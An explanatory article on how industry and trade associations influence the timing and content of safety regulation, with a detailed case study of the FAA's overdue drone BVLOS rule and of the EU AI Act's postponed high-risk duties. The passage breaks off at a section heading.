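# How industry associations shape the timing and content of AI safety regulation through lobbying

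## Industry associations and the making of safety rules

An industry association, also called a trade association, represents companies in one or more industries. Its members pay dues, agree on common positions in committees and employ staff to argue for those positions before legislators and regulators. Much of this work concerns the wording of safety rules, when they take effect and the procedures officials use to apply them. Aircraft makers have lobbied over such rules for about a century, while developers of artificial intelligence (AI) began only in the last few years.

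Most large companies also have their own lobbyists, who can ask for something that only their employer needs, whereas an association has to find a position that competing firms can all accept. Standards bodies, such as the International Organization for Standardization, also bring competitors together, but they produce technical specifications and leave advocacy to others. Campaign funds spend money on elections. The best-known one in AI is Leading the Future, a network of super PACs, which are US funds that may spend without limit on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. According to Transformer's *The GOP consultancy at the heart of the industry's AI fight*, its backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Such funds handle far more money than lobbyists do. The campaign group Issue One, in *New report details how Big Tech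 injects huge sums* (2026), counted over $190 million from technology leaders for super PACs in the 2026 midterm elections, compared with $20 million of federal lobbying by 11 companies and their associations in the first quarter of that year.

Some joint bodies fall between these types. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched the Frontier Model Forum in 2023 to engage with governments on AI policy, but Axios' *Tech lobbying watch* (2023) noted that the group did not plan to lobby.

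Cost is the most obvious reason for competitors to lobby together. A drone start-up cannot afford to keep an aviation lawyer in Washington for the years that a rule may take, but an association with a few hundred dues-paying members can, and its staff become skilled at the work. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) analysed 2,664 substantive public comments that US agencies received on 40 AI matters. At equal length, comments from trade associations and coalitions contained about 1.7 times as many citations as comments from single businesses. They cited legal sources 3.3 times as often and government documents 2.3 times as often, but there was no reliable difference for research articles. Tran and colleagues suggest that firms state their positions and leave the legal argument to their associations. The ratios are only a rough guide to trade associations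 because the category includes other coalitions.

Associations also let companies oppose bills less visibly. A company that sends a letter opposing a child-safety or AI-testing bill under its own name risks bad press. Its association can send the same letter on behalf of the industry, and outsiders cannot tell which members pushed for it and which merely went along.

US antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors but allows them to petition the government jointly. It is stricter about exchanges of technical information. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, the policy researcher Dean Ball (2025) warns that leading AI developers risk violating antitrust law if they share safety research directly, and argues that they need an intermediary. OpenAI has lobbied for legal protection for such sharing.

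Among the associations active on technology and aviation rules are:

- The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), for internet and communications companies, with offices in Washington and Brussels.
- BSA, the Business Software Alliance, for makers of business software.
- The Information Technology Industry Council (ITI), for large hardware, software and services companies.
- NetChoice, which appears in Wisconsin's lobbying register, under *NetChoice*, as a trade association of e-commerce businesses, and which also sues states over their internet laws.
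- The US Chamber of Commerce, for business in general. Hilary Braseth, of the research group OpenSecrets, describes it as the country's largest business advocacy association.
- DigitalEurope, for technology companies and national technology associations in Brussels.
- The Association for Uncrewed Vehicle Systems International (AUVSI), for makers and users of drones and other uncrewed vehicles.
- The General Aviation Manufacturers Association (GAMA), for makers of private and business aircraft.
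- The Aerospace Industries Association (AIA), for US aerospace and defence manufacturers.

### How a safety rule comes about in the United States

A US safety rule begins with a statute in which Congress empowers an agency, such as the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), to regulate something. The statute may also set a date by which the agency must act, called a statutory deadline. At this stage, an association lobbies members of Congress and their aides. It can offer draft clauses or ask for a deadline or limits on the agency's powers. This lobbying can start before a bill is introduced. The US Chamber of Commerce's *Lobbying Report* (2026), which the Chamber signed on 20 July, lists draft legislation on automated vehicles alongside numbered bills such as the SELF DRIVE Act of 2026.

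The agency then writes a proposed rule. If the rule is significant, the draft goes first to the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), a White House office that checks its costs, benefits and fit with the president's policy. OIRA normally has up to 90 days for its review. Its staff meet with outside parties on request and publish a log of the meetings. An association can use such a meeting to dispute the agency's cost estimates before the public has seen the text.

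Publication of the proposed rule begins the notice-and-comment stage. Anyone may submit written comments, and the agency must consider them before it issues the final rule. Comments can also support a later legal challenge, because a court can strike down a rule if the agency ignored a serious objection. Scholars disagree about how often comments change the text. After the comment stage, the draft returns to OIRA for a second review, with a second round of meetings.

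The agency publishes the final rule with its reasons, an effective date and often a later compliance date. Lobbying continues after publication. An association can sue, ask the agency for exemptions or lenient guidance, or ask Congress to cancel the rule through a resolution of disapproval. The Chamber's report lists several such resolutions against the consumer finance regulator's rules, as well as the "implementation" of an aviation law that Congress had passed eight years earlier, in 2018.

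All these steps take time. In *Law Proofing the Future*, the law professor Gregory Dickinson (2026) describes the "ossification" of rulemaking, which has become so burdensome and legally risky that agencies avoid it and turn to guidance documents and informal enforcement, which the public finds harder to follow. A slow procedure helps companies facing a new restriction, although it hurts those waiting for permission.

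### How it comes about in the European Union

With few exceptions, only the European Commission, the Union's executive, can propose an EU law. It collects views beforehand in consultations and workshops, and this is the easiest time for an association to influence a law, since nobody has yet defended a text in public. In LobbyControl's *The EU's 2026 Corporate Lobby League* (2026), the campaign groups LobbyControl and Corporate Europe Observatory report that 114 of the 138 attendees at five "reality check" workshops before a package of digital reforms were companies and nine were civil society organisations. Both groups campaign against corporate influence, but an attendance list is fairly easy to verify. They also cite a count by the news service Table.Media of meetings with the commissioners' personal staffs under the present Commission, in which companies had 40 percent of the meetings,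 business associations 29 percent and non-governmental organisations 16 percent.

The European Parliament and the Council, made up of member states' ministers, each amend the proposal. Associations draft amendments for members of Parliament and reach the ministers through national federations. Negotiators for the Parliament, the Council and the Commission then settle the text, largely in private. By that point a handful of people may decide what a paragraph says, and access to them is more useful than a public campaign.

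After a law is adopted, companies must obey each duty only from its application date, and a complicated law has several such dates. The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, came into force in 2024, and its duties take effect in stages over several years. For technical detail it relies on harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. A company that follows such a standard is legally presumed to comply with the Act. Engineers from the affected companies sit on the drafting committees, so industry helps write the standards and may later cite missing ones as a reason for delay.

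The Commission can also seek to amend a law before all its duties apply. In November 2025 it proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package that would postpone the AI Act's duties for high-risk AI systems. These are systems used for listed sensitive purposes, such as hiring, or as safety components of regulated products.

### Enabling rules and restricting rules

An association's requests depend on what its members may do while no rule exists. An aircraft maker may not put a new design into service until the aviation authority has issued a type certificate for it. In the United States, a company that wants to fly drones beyond the pilot's sight has needed individual permission. Industries in this position therefore press for an early enabling rule, one that permits something otherwise forbidden or allowed only case by case. The FAA's August 2025 proposal on drone flights beyond visual line of sight,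 also in the Chamber's report, is an example.

Most AI developers can sell a chatbot or a program that ranks job applicants without getting permission first. Ball wrote in 2025 that the United States and much of the world were letting AI spread "with very few tailored governance mechanisms". A new rule in that setting usually puts duties or limits on something otherwise allowed. Each month of delay lets developers keep selling without the cost of compliance. Associations therefore ask for a later start date, a narrower scope or a lighter duty.

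Legislators therefore cannot tell much about who gains from a delay without knowing what is delayed. Manufacturers complain to Congress when an agency falls two years behind with a drone rule, but developers can argue for postponing a legal duty when a committee falls two years behind with the AI standard it depends on.

Within one industry, some activities may need approval first while others are allowed until a rule restricts them. AI software that helps diagnose disease may need a medical regulator's approval, in which case its maker, like an aircraft maker, wants quick decisions. An airline association will resist a new inspection duty for planes already in service, much as a software association resists an audit. Industry may even ask for a rule that restricts it if the rule comes with preemption, so that a mild federal rule would displace stricter state laws.

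In June 2026 the US government halted the launch of Anthropic's Fable model over cybersecurity concerns. A month later, federal rules on the release of new models were among the main items on AI companies' lobbying agenda, according to PYMNTS's *AI Companies Ramp Up Lobbying Efforts Amid Pressure in DC* (2026), which draws on the Financial Times. If approval before release became the default for the strongest models, their developers would have good reason to lobby for fast and predictable approvals, as the aviation industry does.

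### Capture or information

Two accounts of lobbying compete, and a person who has to judge a request will usually hear both.

One theory is regulatory capture, in which an industry's influence leads to regulation that serves the industry at the public's expense. The economist George Stigler gave the theory its classic form in 1971, writing that, as a rule, "regulation is acquired by the industry and designed and operated primarily for its benefit" (quoted in Dickinson). The mechanism comes from Mancur Olson's work on collective action and depends on how much each party has at stake. Suppose a rule change saves ten companies $100 million each and costs 300 million people about three dollars each. The companies will pay for a permanent office in Washington, but hardly anyone else will read the proposal.

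Stigler had in mind industries that wanted regulation, for instance because licences kept rivals out. His theory fits AI imperfectly, since AI companies mostly ask for less regulation. Still, postponing rules can also protect established firms. Verdict (2025), a technology magazine, pointed out that extra time for AI models already on the market lets incumbents carry on while newcomers bear the full cost of compliance. People who accept the theory draw opposite lessons from it. LobbyControl wants "firewalls" to keep industry lobbyists away from officials, modelled on the EU's existing commitments on tobacco. Dickinson wants fewer technology-specific laws, because he expects Google and Facebook to shape any that legislators pass, and he would leave most disputes to courts that apply general law.

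In the other account, lobbyists supply information that officials lack. Officials have to decide how long a company needs to document a model, or which failures a flight-control test should cover, and the companies have the relevant facts. Lobbyists choose which facts to share, but they have a reason not to lie, because they will need to deal with the same officials again and an official who has caught a false claim stops listening. In the research on whether comments matter, the finding closest to this account comes from a survey of 115 former officials of the US Environmental Protection Agency, which Tran and colleagues cite. These officials valued comments that contained data and technical recommendations.

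Critics may still worry about "information capture," the legal scholar Wendy Wagner's term for the advantage that well-resourced participants gain from the volume of technical material they submit. Tran and colleagues found little support for the idea that public comments alone produce it in AI policy. Comments from universities and civil society groups had more than twice as many citations as business comments of the same length, and businesses relied heavily on websites as sources. Only 1.6 percent of the research works that associations and coalitions cited were their own, compared with 15.6 percent for businesses and 40 percent for universities.

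This counts against the view that regulators are overwhelmed with industry science. It also fits poorly with the more favorable account of industry's role, since the firms that know most about AI put fairly little documented evidence on the public record. Citations are a narrow measure, though, because they miss what an engineer explains in a meeting. Some of the 40 matters were also requests for information rather than proposed rules.

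The AI Act's postponement supports both readings. Supporters of the delay, Verdict reported, said that the standards were unfinished and that firms needed time to adapt. Critics saw a law on fundamental rights put off after an intense campaign by rich companies. Anyone can check whether the standards are finished, and lobbying does not change the answer. But unfinished standards do not settle how long a delay should last or what should protect people in the meantime, and these are the questions on which the interests of industry and the public are most likely to differ. Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist cited by Tran and colleagues, cautions that a rule that matches one group's preferences is not by itself proof of capture.

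### What the lobbying registers show

Under the US Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995, companies, associations and lobbying firms file quarterly reports with Congress that list their spending to the nearest $10,000, the bills and rules they worked on, the bodies they contacted and the names of their lobbyists. The aviation part of the Chamber's report lists nine lobbyists, both houses of Congress and seven executive bodies, from the FAA to the National Security Council. The Chamber does not have to state whether it supports the drone rule, which officials it met or how much of its budget it spent on the subject. The Brazilian magazine Exame, in *OpenAI, Anthropic e Nvidia batem recordes de gastos com lobby nos EUA* (2026), notes that AI companies' entries likewise do not show whether they support or oppose a measure, and that the amount spent does not show whether the lobbying succeeded. Readers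 have to look for positions in comment letters and testimony.

Much influence does not appear in federal lobbying reports. Tech Oversight Project, a group hostile to the large technology companies, warns that the data in its *Lobbying Tracker* (2026) leave out state and local lobbying, think tanks, academic centres and lawsuits. The tracker's headline figure of $1.3 billion since 2020 for seven companies and their allied groups also needs care, because it includes all of the allied groups' federal lobbying, whatever the subject.

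Filers may also choose among three accounting methods, one based on the lobbying law and two on the tax code. According to Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026), Nvidia reported $2.15 million for the third quarter of 2026 under a tax-code method, while Anthropic reported $2.11 million and OpenAI $1.53 million under the lobbying-law method, so the figures cannot be compared exactly. The filings add up to $5.79 million. The Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, published a total of $7.5 million, but the sum of the filings is safer to quote.

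National totals also vary. Bloomberg Government put federal lobbying in 2025 at about $5.3 billion, while Sullivan and Ngo's *Lobbying firms took in a record $5 billion in 2025* put it at $5.08 billion. Legis1, a commercial tracker, explains that publishers treat amended filings and subsidiaries differently, and that a tally can count outside firms' fees more than once. Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead* puts Washington lobbyists' income from AI work in 2025 at almost $130 million. Filers do not divide their spending by subject, so any such figure depends on how analysts allocate that spending.

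Technology associations report spending much less on lobbying than their largest members do. Issue One's *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026) reports that 11 companies and their leading associations spent $41.8 million from January to June 2026, up 10 percent on a year earlier. (The subtitle wrongly gives the period as April to June.) In the second quarter, Meta spent nearly $6 million, while the associations TechNet and NetChoice spent $440,000 and $60,000. The main exception is the US Chamber of Commerce, which by Legis1's count spent $71.2 million in 2025, more than any other organisation, but on behalf of every kind of business.

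The EU's Transparency Register is voluntary, though organisations need an entry for some kinds of access, such as passes to the Parliament. Companies and associations declare their yearly lobbying budget in bands, for example €100,000 to €199,999, and update it on a date they choose. Using the bottom of each band, LobbyControl found that, as of May 2026, 173 companies and associations each declared at least €1 million, for a total of €381.75 million. The 23 in technology declared €73 million, more than those in finance, energy or chemicals.

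A higher figure for technology, €151 million a year, comes from an earlier study of the whole digital sector by the same two groups. That study included small spenders, so the difference between its figure and the €73 million is not a fall in spending. According to Digital Watch's *Big Tech ramps up Brussels lobbying as EU considers easing digital rules*, the sector had spent €113 million in 2023, and the number of full-time lobbyists had since risen from 699 to 890. Euronews (2025) reported that ten organisations accounted for €49 million. DigitalEurope was the only association among them, and many large technology companies are its members, so some membership fees may be counted in both the companies' budgets and DigitalEurope's.

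Some entries in the register are too low and others are too high. The European aerospace and defence association, ASD, declares between €300,000 and €399,999, although 18 of its staff spend part of their time on advocacy and it holds 14 passes to the Parliament. LobbyControl sees such cases as a sign that its own total is too low. Yet when it and Corporate Europe Observatory complained about suspect entries in 2025, the resulting corrections came to €47.7 million, of which only €2.45 million were additions and the rest were reductions and deletions. LobbyControl has since dropped 16 implausibly large entries from its count, but a single company's or association's figure still needs to be checked against its staff and passes before anyone relies on it.

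## Obtaining a statutory deadline for the regulator

Associations whose members are waiting for an enabling rule can ask Congress to set a deadline for the agency to issue it. Legislators find this request easy to grant because a statutory deadline adds nothing to the budget and appears to leave the safety decision with the regulator. But US agencies miss about half of these deadlines, or more by some counts, and the consequences of missing one depend on the statute's exact wording.

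### Getting the date into law

Congress rarely spends floor time on a bill to speed up one rule, so associations look for a larger bill that has to pass and can carry the deadline. In aviation this is the FAA's reauthorization act, which renews the agency's funding and programmes every few years. According to AIN's *Now Law, FAA/NTSB Bill Tackles Range of Aviation Issues* (2024), the act President Biden signed on 16 May 2024 ran to 1,000 pages and contained more than 1,200 measures. By the final vote, a legislator could do little to block one measure without holding up the rest.

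Section 930 of the act ordered the FAA to write a rule on drone flights beyond visual line of sight (BVLOS). Magill (2024), in *FAA Directed to Devise Final Rule for BVLOS Flights Within 20 Months*, called it the most significant of many provisions that the drone industry had long sought. In October 2024, 19 members of the House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee (2024), from both parties, wrote that Congress had included it because the FAA was approving such flights through "ad hoc, individual" waivers and exemptions, which caused delay and uncertainty. The industry makes the same complaint. Because lobbying reports do not show who drafts a clause, the match could reflect lobbying or legislators seeing the problem for themselves.

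If the regulator misses the statutory deadline, the association can testify about the delay, collect signatures from other industries and publish the number of days lost. Washington Monthly describes regulatory deadlines as essentially nonbinding, because Congress and interest groups can do little about a missed one except embarrass the agency. This is an overstatement where a court is willing to enforce the deadline, but public embarrassment was a large part of AUVSI's campaign for the drone rule.

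### What the clause has to settle

A deadline binds the agency only if the statute orders it to act. *Agency Delay* (2018), a Congressional Research Service guide for members of Congress, gives the example of an immigration law that expresses only the "sense of Congress" that officials should process applications within 180 days. Judges take such a time frame into account, but the agency may lawfully exceed it.

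The drafters also have to choose the date from which a deadline is counted. Section 930, now in the U.S. Code's *Beyond visual line of sight operations for unmanned aircraft systems*, gave the FAA four months from enactment to propose a rule and 16 months from publication of the proposal to issue the final one. The House members described this as a final rule within 20 months of enactment, which would have meant 16 January 2026. But because the 16 months run from publication, a late proposal postpones the final deadline by the same amount. The FAA published its proposal 325 days late, which moved the final deadline to 7 December 2026. A fixed calendar date for the final rule would prevent this, though a late proposal would then leave less time for comments.

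An association can seek a deadline for the proposed rule, the final rule or both. A deadline for the proposal gets the text published, but operators cannot fly drones under a rule that is only proposed. *Federal Agency Compliance with Congressional Regulatory Deadlines* (Atherley 2015), a study for the R Street Institute, identified nearly 3,800 statutory deadlines for proposed or final rules, of which only 667 were for proposals. It also cites research in which agencies took 500 to 600 days on average to turn a proposal into a final rule. Complex proposals can take years to prepare. Four months would have been far too short for a new drone rule, but the FAA had already begun work, and under Section 930 it did not have to change the scope of rulemaking already under way.

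A deadline clause may also contain instructions on substance. Under Section 930, the FAA's process for accepting drones "shall not require" a type certificate, although it may allow one. Drone makers may gain more from this exemption than from the deadline, because makers of conventional aircraft have to go through type certification. This is a reason for anyone who receives a request for a deadline to read the whole clause.

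Section 930 states no consequence for missing either date. Congress can add one by means of a "hammer", a penalty that takes effect automatically. The Congressional Research Service gives three examples:

- A 1984 law on hazardous waste banned certain disposal methods unless the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) issued rules on them in time.
- A 1990 law on food labels turned the Food and Drug Administration's proposed rules into final ones if the agency had not finished within 24 months.
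- A 1988 spending law withheld part of the budget of certain offices until their agency issued a rule.

The penalty for missing a deadline determines who wants the agency to finish. The waste law gave disposal companies a reason to press for rules that would restrict them, because the alternative was a ban. The labelling law favoured those who liked the proposed rule, which would take effect if the agency was late. If Section 930 had contained a penalty like the labelling law's, drone companies could have started flying under a proposed rule that the FAA had not yet corrected in response to comments.

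Hammers, which are statutory consequences that take effect automatically if an agency misses a deadline, do seem to work. The Food and Drug Administration habitually missed deadlines but largely met the one for food labels, which had a hammer. A case study cited by the Congressional Research Service found that the agency neglected other duties to meet it, left decisions to lower-level staff and arguably had too little time for some scientific questions.

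### What a court can do about a missed deadline

The Administrative Procedure Act, the general law on how US agencies make decisions, lets people harmed by an agency's delay sue. Under section 706(1), courts must "compel agency action unlawfully withheld or unreasonably delayed". The plaintiff has to identify a specific action that the agency is required to take. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, rejected a suit seeking federal protection for river herring because the statute provided only that officials "may" draw up a plan.

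If Congress set no deadline, most courts apply six considerations from a 1984 case, *Telecommunications Research & Action Center v. FCC*, known as the TRAC factors:

1. The time an agency takes must follow a "rule of reason".
2. A timetable from Congress can supply the content of that rule.
3. Delay is less tolerable where human health and welfare are at stake than in economic regulation.
4. The court should consider how an order to hurry would affect the agency's other priorities.
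5. It should consider what interests the delay harms, and how badly.
6. It need not find that the agency acted improperly.

Results under this test are hard to predict. In the TRAC case, the judges accepted a five-year delay over telephone charges. In another case, they found three years too long for a rule on workers' exposure to ethylene oxide, a dangerous gas, and ordered a proposal within 30 days. The test's emphasis on health puts most industry plaintiffs at a disadvantage, because a delay in an enabling rule mainly costs companies money, while a delay in a restricting rule may leave people in danger.

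Courts disagree about what a statutory deadline changes. In *Forest Guardians v. Babbitt*, the Secretary of the Interior had missed a one-year deadline for designating the habitat of the Rio Grande silvery minnow, an endangered fish. He blamed a backlog from a 13-month spending freeze that Congress had imposed. The Tenth Circuit, a federal appeals court in the western United States, held that courts have no discretion to excuse such a delay. Under its reading, an agency that misses a statutory deadline has "unlawfully withheld" action, and judges must order it to act. The Ninth Circuit, which covers the West Coast, agrees.

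The D.C. Circuit still weighs the TRAC factors and counts the missed deadline as one consideration among several. In *In re Barr Laboratories*, it refused to order faster action on a generic drug maker's applications, although the regulator admitted repeatedly missing a 180-day deadline. The regulator was behind on all such applications, and an order would only have moved one company to the front of the queue.

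A plaintiff who wins gets only a deadline, because a court cannot dictate the content of the rule. Agencies take deadlines from judges more seriously than those from Congress. Atherley found that they met nearly 80 percent of court-set deadlines, compared with about half of statutory ones. This may be partly because a judge usually sets a deadline late in the process, after the agency has explained how much work remains.

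Section 930 uses "shall" for both duties, and both concern one specific rule, so a drone company that was losing business would have had a plausible case from September 2024. Its chances would have been better in the Tenth Circuit than in Washington. But suing carries a risk for such companies, because they need the FAA's cooperation on their waivers while there is no rule.

### The drone rule from 2024 to 2026

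The FAA's proposal was due on 16 September 2024. A draft went through White House review at OIRA that autumn, but the administration changed before the FAA published it. In June 2025, AUVSI's president, Michael Robbins, told the House aviation subcommittee that the deadline had passed 261 days earlier, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *AUVSI Testifies Before House Aviation Subcommittee on FAA Reauthorization Implementation*. He welcomed the growing number of waivers but argued that case-by-case approval was holding back investment. He wanted the government to publish the draft at once and settle disagreements during the comment period, rather than wait for a perfect text.

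That same month, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025) and 15 other associations wrote to the Office of Management and Budget, which includes OIRA, asking it to finish the review promptly. Only two of the signatories, AUVSI and the Small UAV Coalition, mainly represent the drone industry. Most of the others represent potential customers, such as oil companies, railways, electric utilities, film studios and retailers.

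The new Trump administration had ordered agencies to rescind ten regulations for each new one, so the signatory associations described the drone rule as deregulation. They argued that a single national standard would replace "costly, time-consuming, and cumbersome" waivers. Deregulation is a fair description of an enabling rule. Their safety argument was weaker, because they promised safer work for infrastructure inspectors and a high standard of aviation safety but gave no data on the risk of collisions.

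On 6 June 2025 the President signed Executive Order 14307, "Unleashing American Drone Dominance". The order gave the FAA 30 days to propose the rule and 240 days to publish the final version, setting deadlines of 6 July 2025 and 1 February 2026 (White House, 2025). By 29 July, Robbins said, the proposed rule was 316 days past Congress's deadline and 23 days past the President's (Unmanned Airspace, *Critical Congressional, Presidential BVLOS deadlines missed*, 2025). He did not blame the FAA, whose efforts he called "herculean", but pointed to turf battles within the government and noted that the Transportation Security Administration was now a joint author of the rule.

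His account shows a weakness of the statutory deadline. Congress had set it for the head of the FAA, but other agencies and the White House could also delay the text. Farber and O'Connell (2014) describe a similar earlier case, in which food-safety rules were held up at OIRA and proposed a year after the statutory date. A court then ordered the regulator to finish them.

The FAA published the proposal, known as Part 108, on 7 August 2025 and gave the public 60 days to comment on more than 700 pages. Two commenters asked for more time. One wanted ten extra days or a round of replies, and the other, the company Sky Sail Balloons, wanted a general extension and separate comment on each part of the rule. The FAA refused both requests in *Normalizing Unmanned Aircraft Systems Beyond Visual Line of Sight Operations* (2025), explaining that the President's 240-day target required "extraordinary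 measures" and left no room for an extension. The deadline set by Congress would have allowed ten more days, since it still left the FAA 14 months after the comment period closed.

The FAA received about 3,100 comments, many of them about how drones and crewed aircraft would detect and give way to each other. On 28 January 2026, four days before the President's target date, the agency reopened comments on that subject for two weeks, which FLYING called an atypical move. A commenter again asked for more time, and the FAA again refused, explaining in *Normalizing Unmanned Aircraft Systems Beyond Visual Line of Sight Operations* (2026) that delay would harm drone operators, manufacturers and others who were relying on the rule to expand. The refusal in September had saved very little time, though a longer first round might not have prevented the reopening.

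Robbins had asked for an imperfect draft, and the drone industry also needed changes to the one the FAA proposed. DLA Piper's *FAA's proposed Part 108 BVLOS Rule* (2025) reports that drone companies' associations objected, among other things, to the lack of a clear path from existing waivers to the new system.

FedScoop's *DOT pushes back on drone industry calls for speedy rules* attributes the missed February date to a long government shutdown and the reopened comments. In July 2026 Pete Meachum, chief of staff at the Department of Transportation, told a drone industry event that there had been "pressure to get the rule out" and that the transportation secretary did not want to lock in today's technology or protect incumbents. A rushed rule could do both, since officials short of time are likely to write it around equipment that established companies already sell.

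The final rule went to OIRA on 10 July 2026. It was still there on 3 December, four days before the statutory deadline, according to *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026). By then the review had lasted 146 days, and the normal limit is 90.

| Step | Source of the deadline | Due | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed rule | Section 930 | 16 September 2024 | Published 7 August 2025, 325 days late |
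| Proposed rule | Executive Order 14307 | 6 July 2025 | Published 7 August 2025, 32 days late |
| Final rule | Executive Order 14307 | 1 February 2026 | Still at OIRA on 3 December 2026, 305 days late |
| Final rule | Section 930 | 7 December 2026 | Still at OIRA on 3 December 2026 |

Meanwhile, the FAA kept approving flights individually. In November 2026 it allowed the company Skyways to fly a drone from the Louisiana coast to a Shell platform, according to RTTNews' *FAA Authorizes Long-Range Drone Operations Over Gulf Of America* (2026).

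Robbins had also pressed for an overdue rule that would restrict his members. In 2016 Congress told the FAA to create a process for operators of sensitive sites to request limits on nearby drone flights. The agency took about ten years to propose one. NATA's *FAA Extends Comment Period on Proposed Drone Restrictions Near Fixed-Site Facilities* (2026) reports that the agency then extended the comment period to 5 August 2026. Drone companies can want such a rule because one national procedure is easier to plan around than uncertainty about where they may fly.

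### The Small Airplane Revitalization Act

GAMA, the association of private and business aircraft makers, had backed a similar demand a decade earlier, and in that case Congress did pass a separate bill. The Small Airplane Revitalization Act, signed on 27 November 2013, ordered the FAA to issue a final rule by 15 December 2015 reorganising Part 23, its design standards for small aeroplanes. Manufacturers argued that the old standards prescribed technical solutions in such detail that even new safety equipment was slow and expensive to certify. A committee of FAA and industry representatives had already recommended a different approach, and Congress wrote the committee's main ideas into the Act.

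The FAA published its proposal in March 2016, three months after the final rule was due. It announced the final rule on 16 December 2016, a year and a day late, and the rule took effect in August 2017. The rule covers aeroplanes with up to 19 passenger seats and a maximum take-off weight of 19,000 pounds. It replaces detailed prescriptions with performance requirements, which a manufacturer can meet by following technical standards that industry bodies write and the FAA accepts. It also added requirements on loss of control and on flight in icing conditions.

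A fixed calendar date did not make the FAA finish on time. But the agency took only nine months to get from proposal to final rule on Part 23, whereas the drone rule was still unfinished almost 16 months after it was proposed. The most likely explanation is that Part 23 mainly concerned manufacturers and the FAA, who had already worked out the approach together. The drone rule also places requirements on pilots who already use the airspace and don't sell drones. Two cases are weak evidence, but they suggest that a deadline helps more when the main parties have already agreed on the substance.

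### How often deadlines work, and at what cost

The best-known study of statutory deadlines is by the legal scholars Jacob Gersen and Anne Joseph O'Connell. *Deadlines in Administrative Law* (2008) examined federal rulemakings from 1988 to 2003 and found that agencies met the statutory deadline only 27 percent of the time. The average rulemaking took 511 days, and a deadline shortened the process by about 100 days, an effect Gersen and O'Connell call modest. They also found that Congress tends to attach deadlines to more important rules. This makes the effect of the deadline itself hard to isolate, since such rules may take longer because they are difficult or move faster because senior officials care about them.

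Atherley's figure for 1995 to 2014 is higher, with agencies meeting between 46 and 51 percent of deadlines. This is probably in part because he relied on due dates that agencies reported themselves, gave them the benefit of the doubt where dates were vague and counted temporary rules as successes. Other counts are closer to the lower figure. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the EPA had missed 76 percent of its deadlines under the 1990 Clean Air Act amendments. Bertelli and Doherty (2019), in *Setting the Regulatory Agenda*, point out that in extreme cases an agency never issues the required rule.

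Deadlines also affect procedure. Gersen and O'Connell found that agencies facing a deadline made more use of interim final rules, which agencies generally issue without first proposing them and open to comment afterwards. An agency may normally skip the proposal only for "good cause". A deadline alone does not qualify, but courts have let agencies skip the proposal when the time was very short and the statute especially complicated. Gersen and O'Connell warn that agencies may come to use deadlines to avoid notice and comment.

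GAO's *Federal Rulemaking* (2026) reports that agencies issued 116 major interim final rules without a prior proposal between January 2013 and January 2025, many of them in response to the COVID-19 pandemic. For 53 of these rules, agencies said the usual procedure was "impracticable", the reason they tend to give when a statutory deadline or other time limit applies. They had followed up only 52 of the 116 with a final rule. People affected by the other 64 could comment, but agencies had not answered them in a final rule. With drones, by contrast, the FAA published a proposal and took comments, and shortened only the time it allowed for them.

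Despite this record, there is a good case for deadlines. An agency with too much to do will put off a difficult rule that nobody forces it to finish, and members of Congress have little time to check. A deadline lets outsiders check for them. Regulating by waiver also takes up staff time on both sides, because each waiver requires an application and a decision, and this burden weighs most on small operators. By July 2025 the FAA had more than 657 active waivers for BVLOS flights, and approvals had risen 88 percent in a year. While the rule was delayed, the flights took place anyway, under safety conditions that the FAA set one operator at a time.

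However, legislators seldom know how long a rule should take, and a deadline cannot solve a technical problem. In February 2026, GAO reported that questions remained about how drones flying beyond visual line of sight (BVLOS) would avoid other aircraft. According to AVweb's *BVLOS is Growing. Are We Ready to Share the Skies?*, most approved operations rely heavily on signals from aircraft that broadcast their position, but some low-flying aircraft do not have to send them. Much of the equipment that could detect those aircraft is still too heavy, expensive or prone to interference.

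Deadlines also move staff away from other work, which an agency must often delay unless it gets more staff. Only about 8 percent of the rulemakings that Gersen and O'Connell studied had a deadline, so a deadline puts a rule ahead of many others, including safety rules that no association is lobbying for. Congress can reduce these delays by paying for more staff, as the judges in *Barr Laboratories* also suggested.

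## Postponing the date on which safety duties begin

Unlike the drone makers, companies facing a rule that restricts them benefit from delay. Once legislators have passed such a rule, its start date is often the easiest part to change, because people who would never vote to repeal a safety duty may agree to postpone it. In July 2026 the EU postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk AI systems by 16 months for some systems and 12 months for others.

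### How legislators move an application date

The AI Act's application dates are written into the law itself, so only an amending law can change them, and it must be in force before the old date arrives. The simplest kind is a "stop-the-clock" law, which changes the dates but not the duties. The EU had already used one for companies' sustainability duties. By early June 2025 the Polish government, which then chaired the Council, had suggested one for the AI Act in a paper, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons (2025).

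Supporters of the delay argued mainly that the standards were not ready. The Act sets out in broad terms what a high-risk AI system must achieve, and the standards are supposed to turn this into "a very clear list of how to comply", as the lawyer Andreas Splittgerber put it in TechTarget's *EU AI Act compliance deadline is here* (2026). A company can comply without the standards, but it then has to decide for itself, for example, how accurate a program that ranks job applicants must be, and an authority may later disagree. Small companies are least able to bear that risk. The web page for European DIGITAL SME Alliance's *Help Europe Lead in AI*, a joint letter on the Act's timetable, has two countdowns, one to the start of the high-risk duties and one to the expected completion of the standards.

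This is a good argument for waiting until a particular standard is ready, but a weaker one for postponing duties that do not depend on engineering standards. For example, some organisations that use high-risk AI systems must assess the effects on people's fundamental rights, and the Act provides a questionnaire for this. The EU postponed that duty along with the rest.

### The letter of July 2025 and the replies

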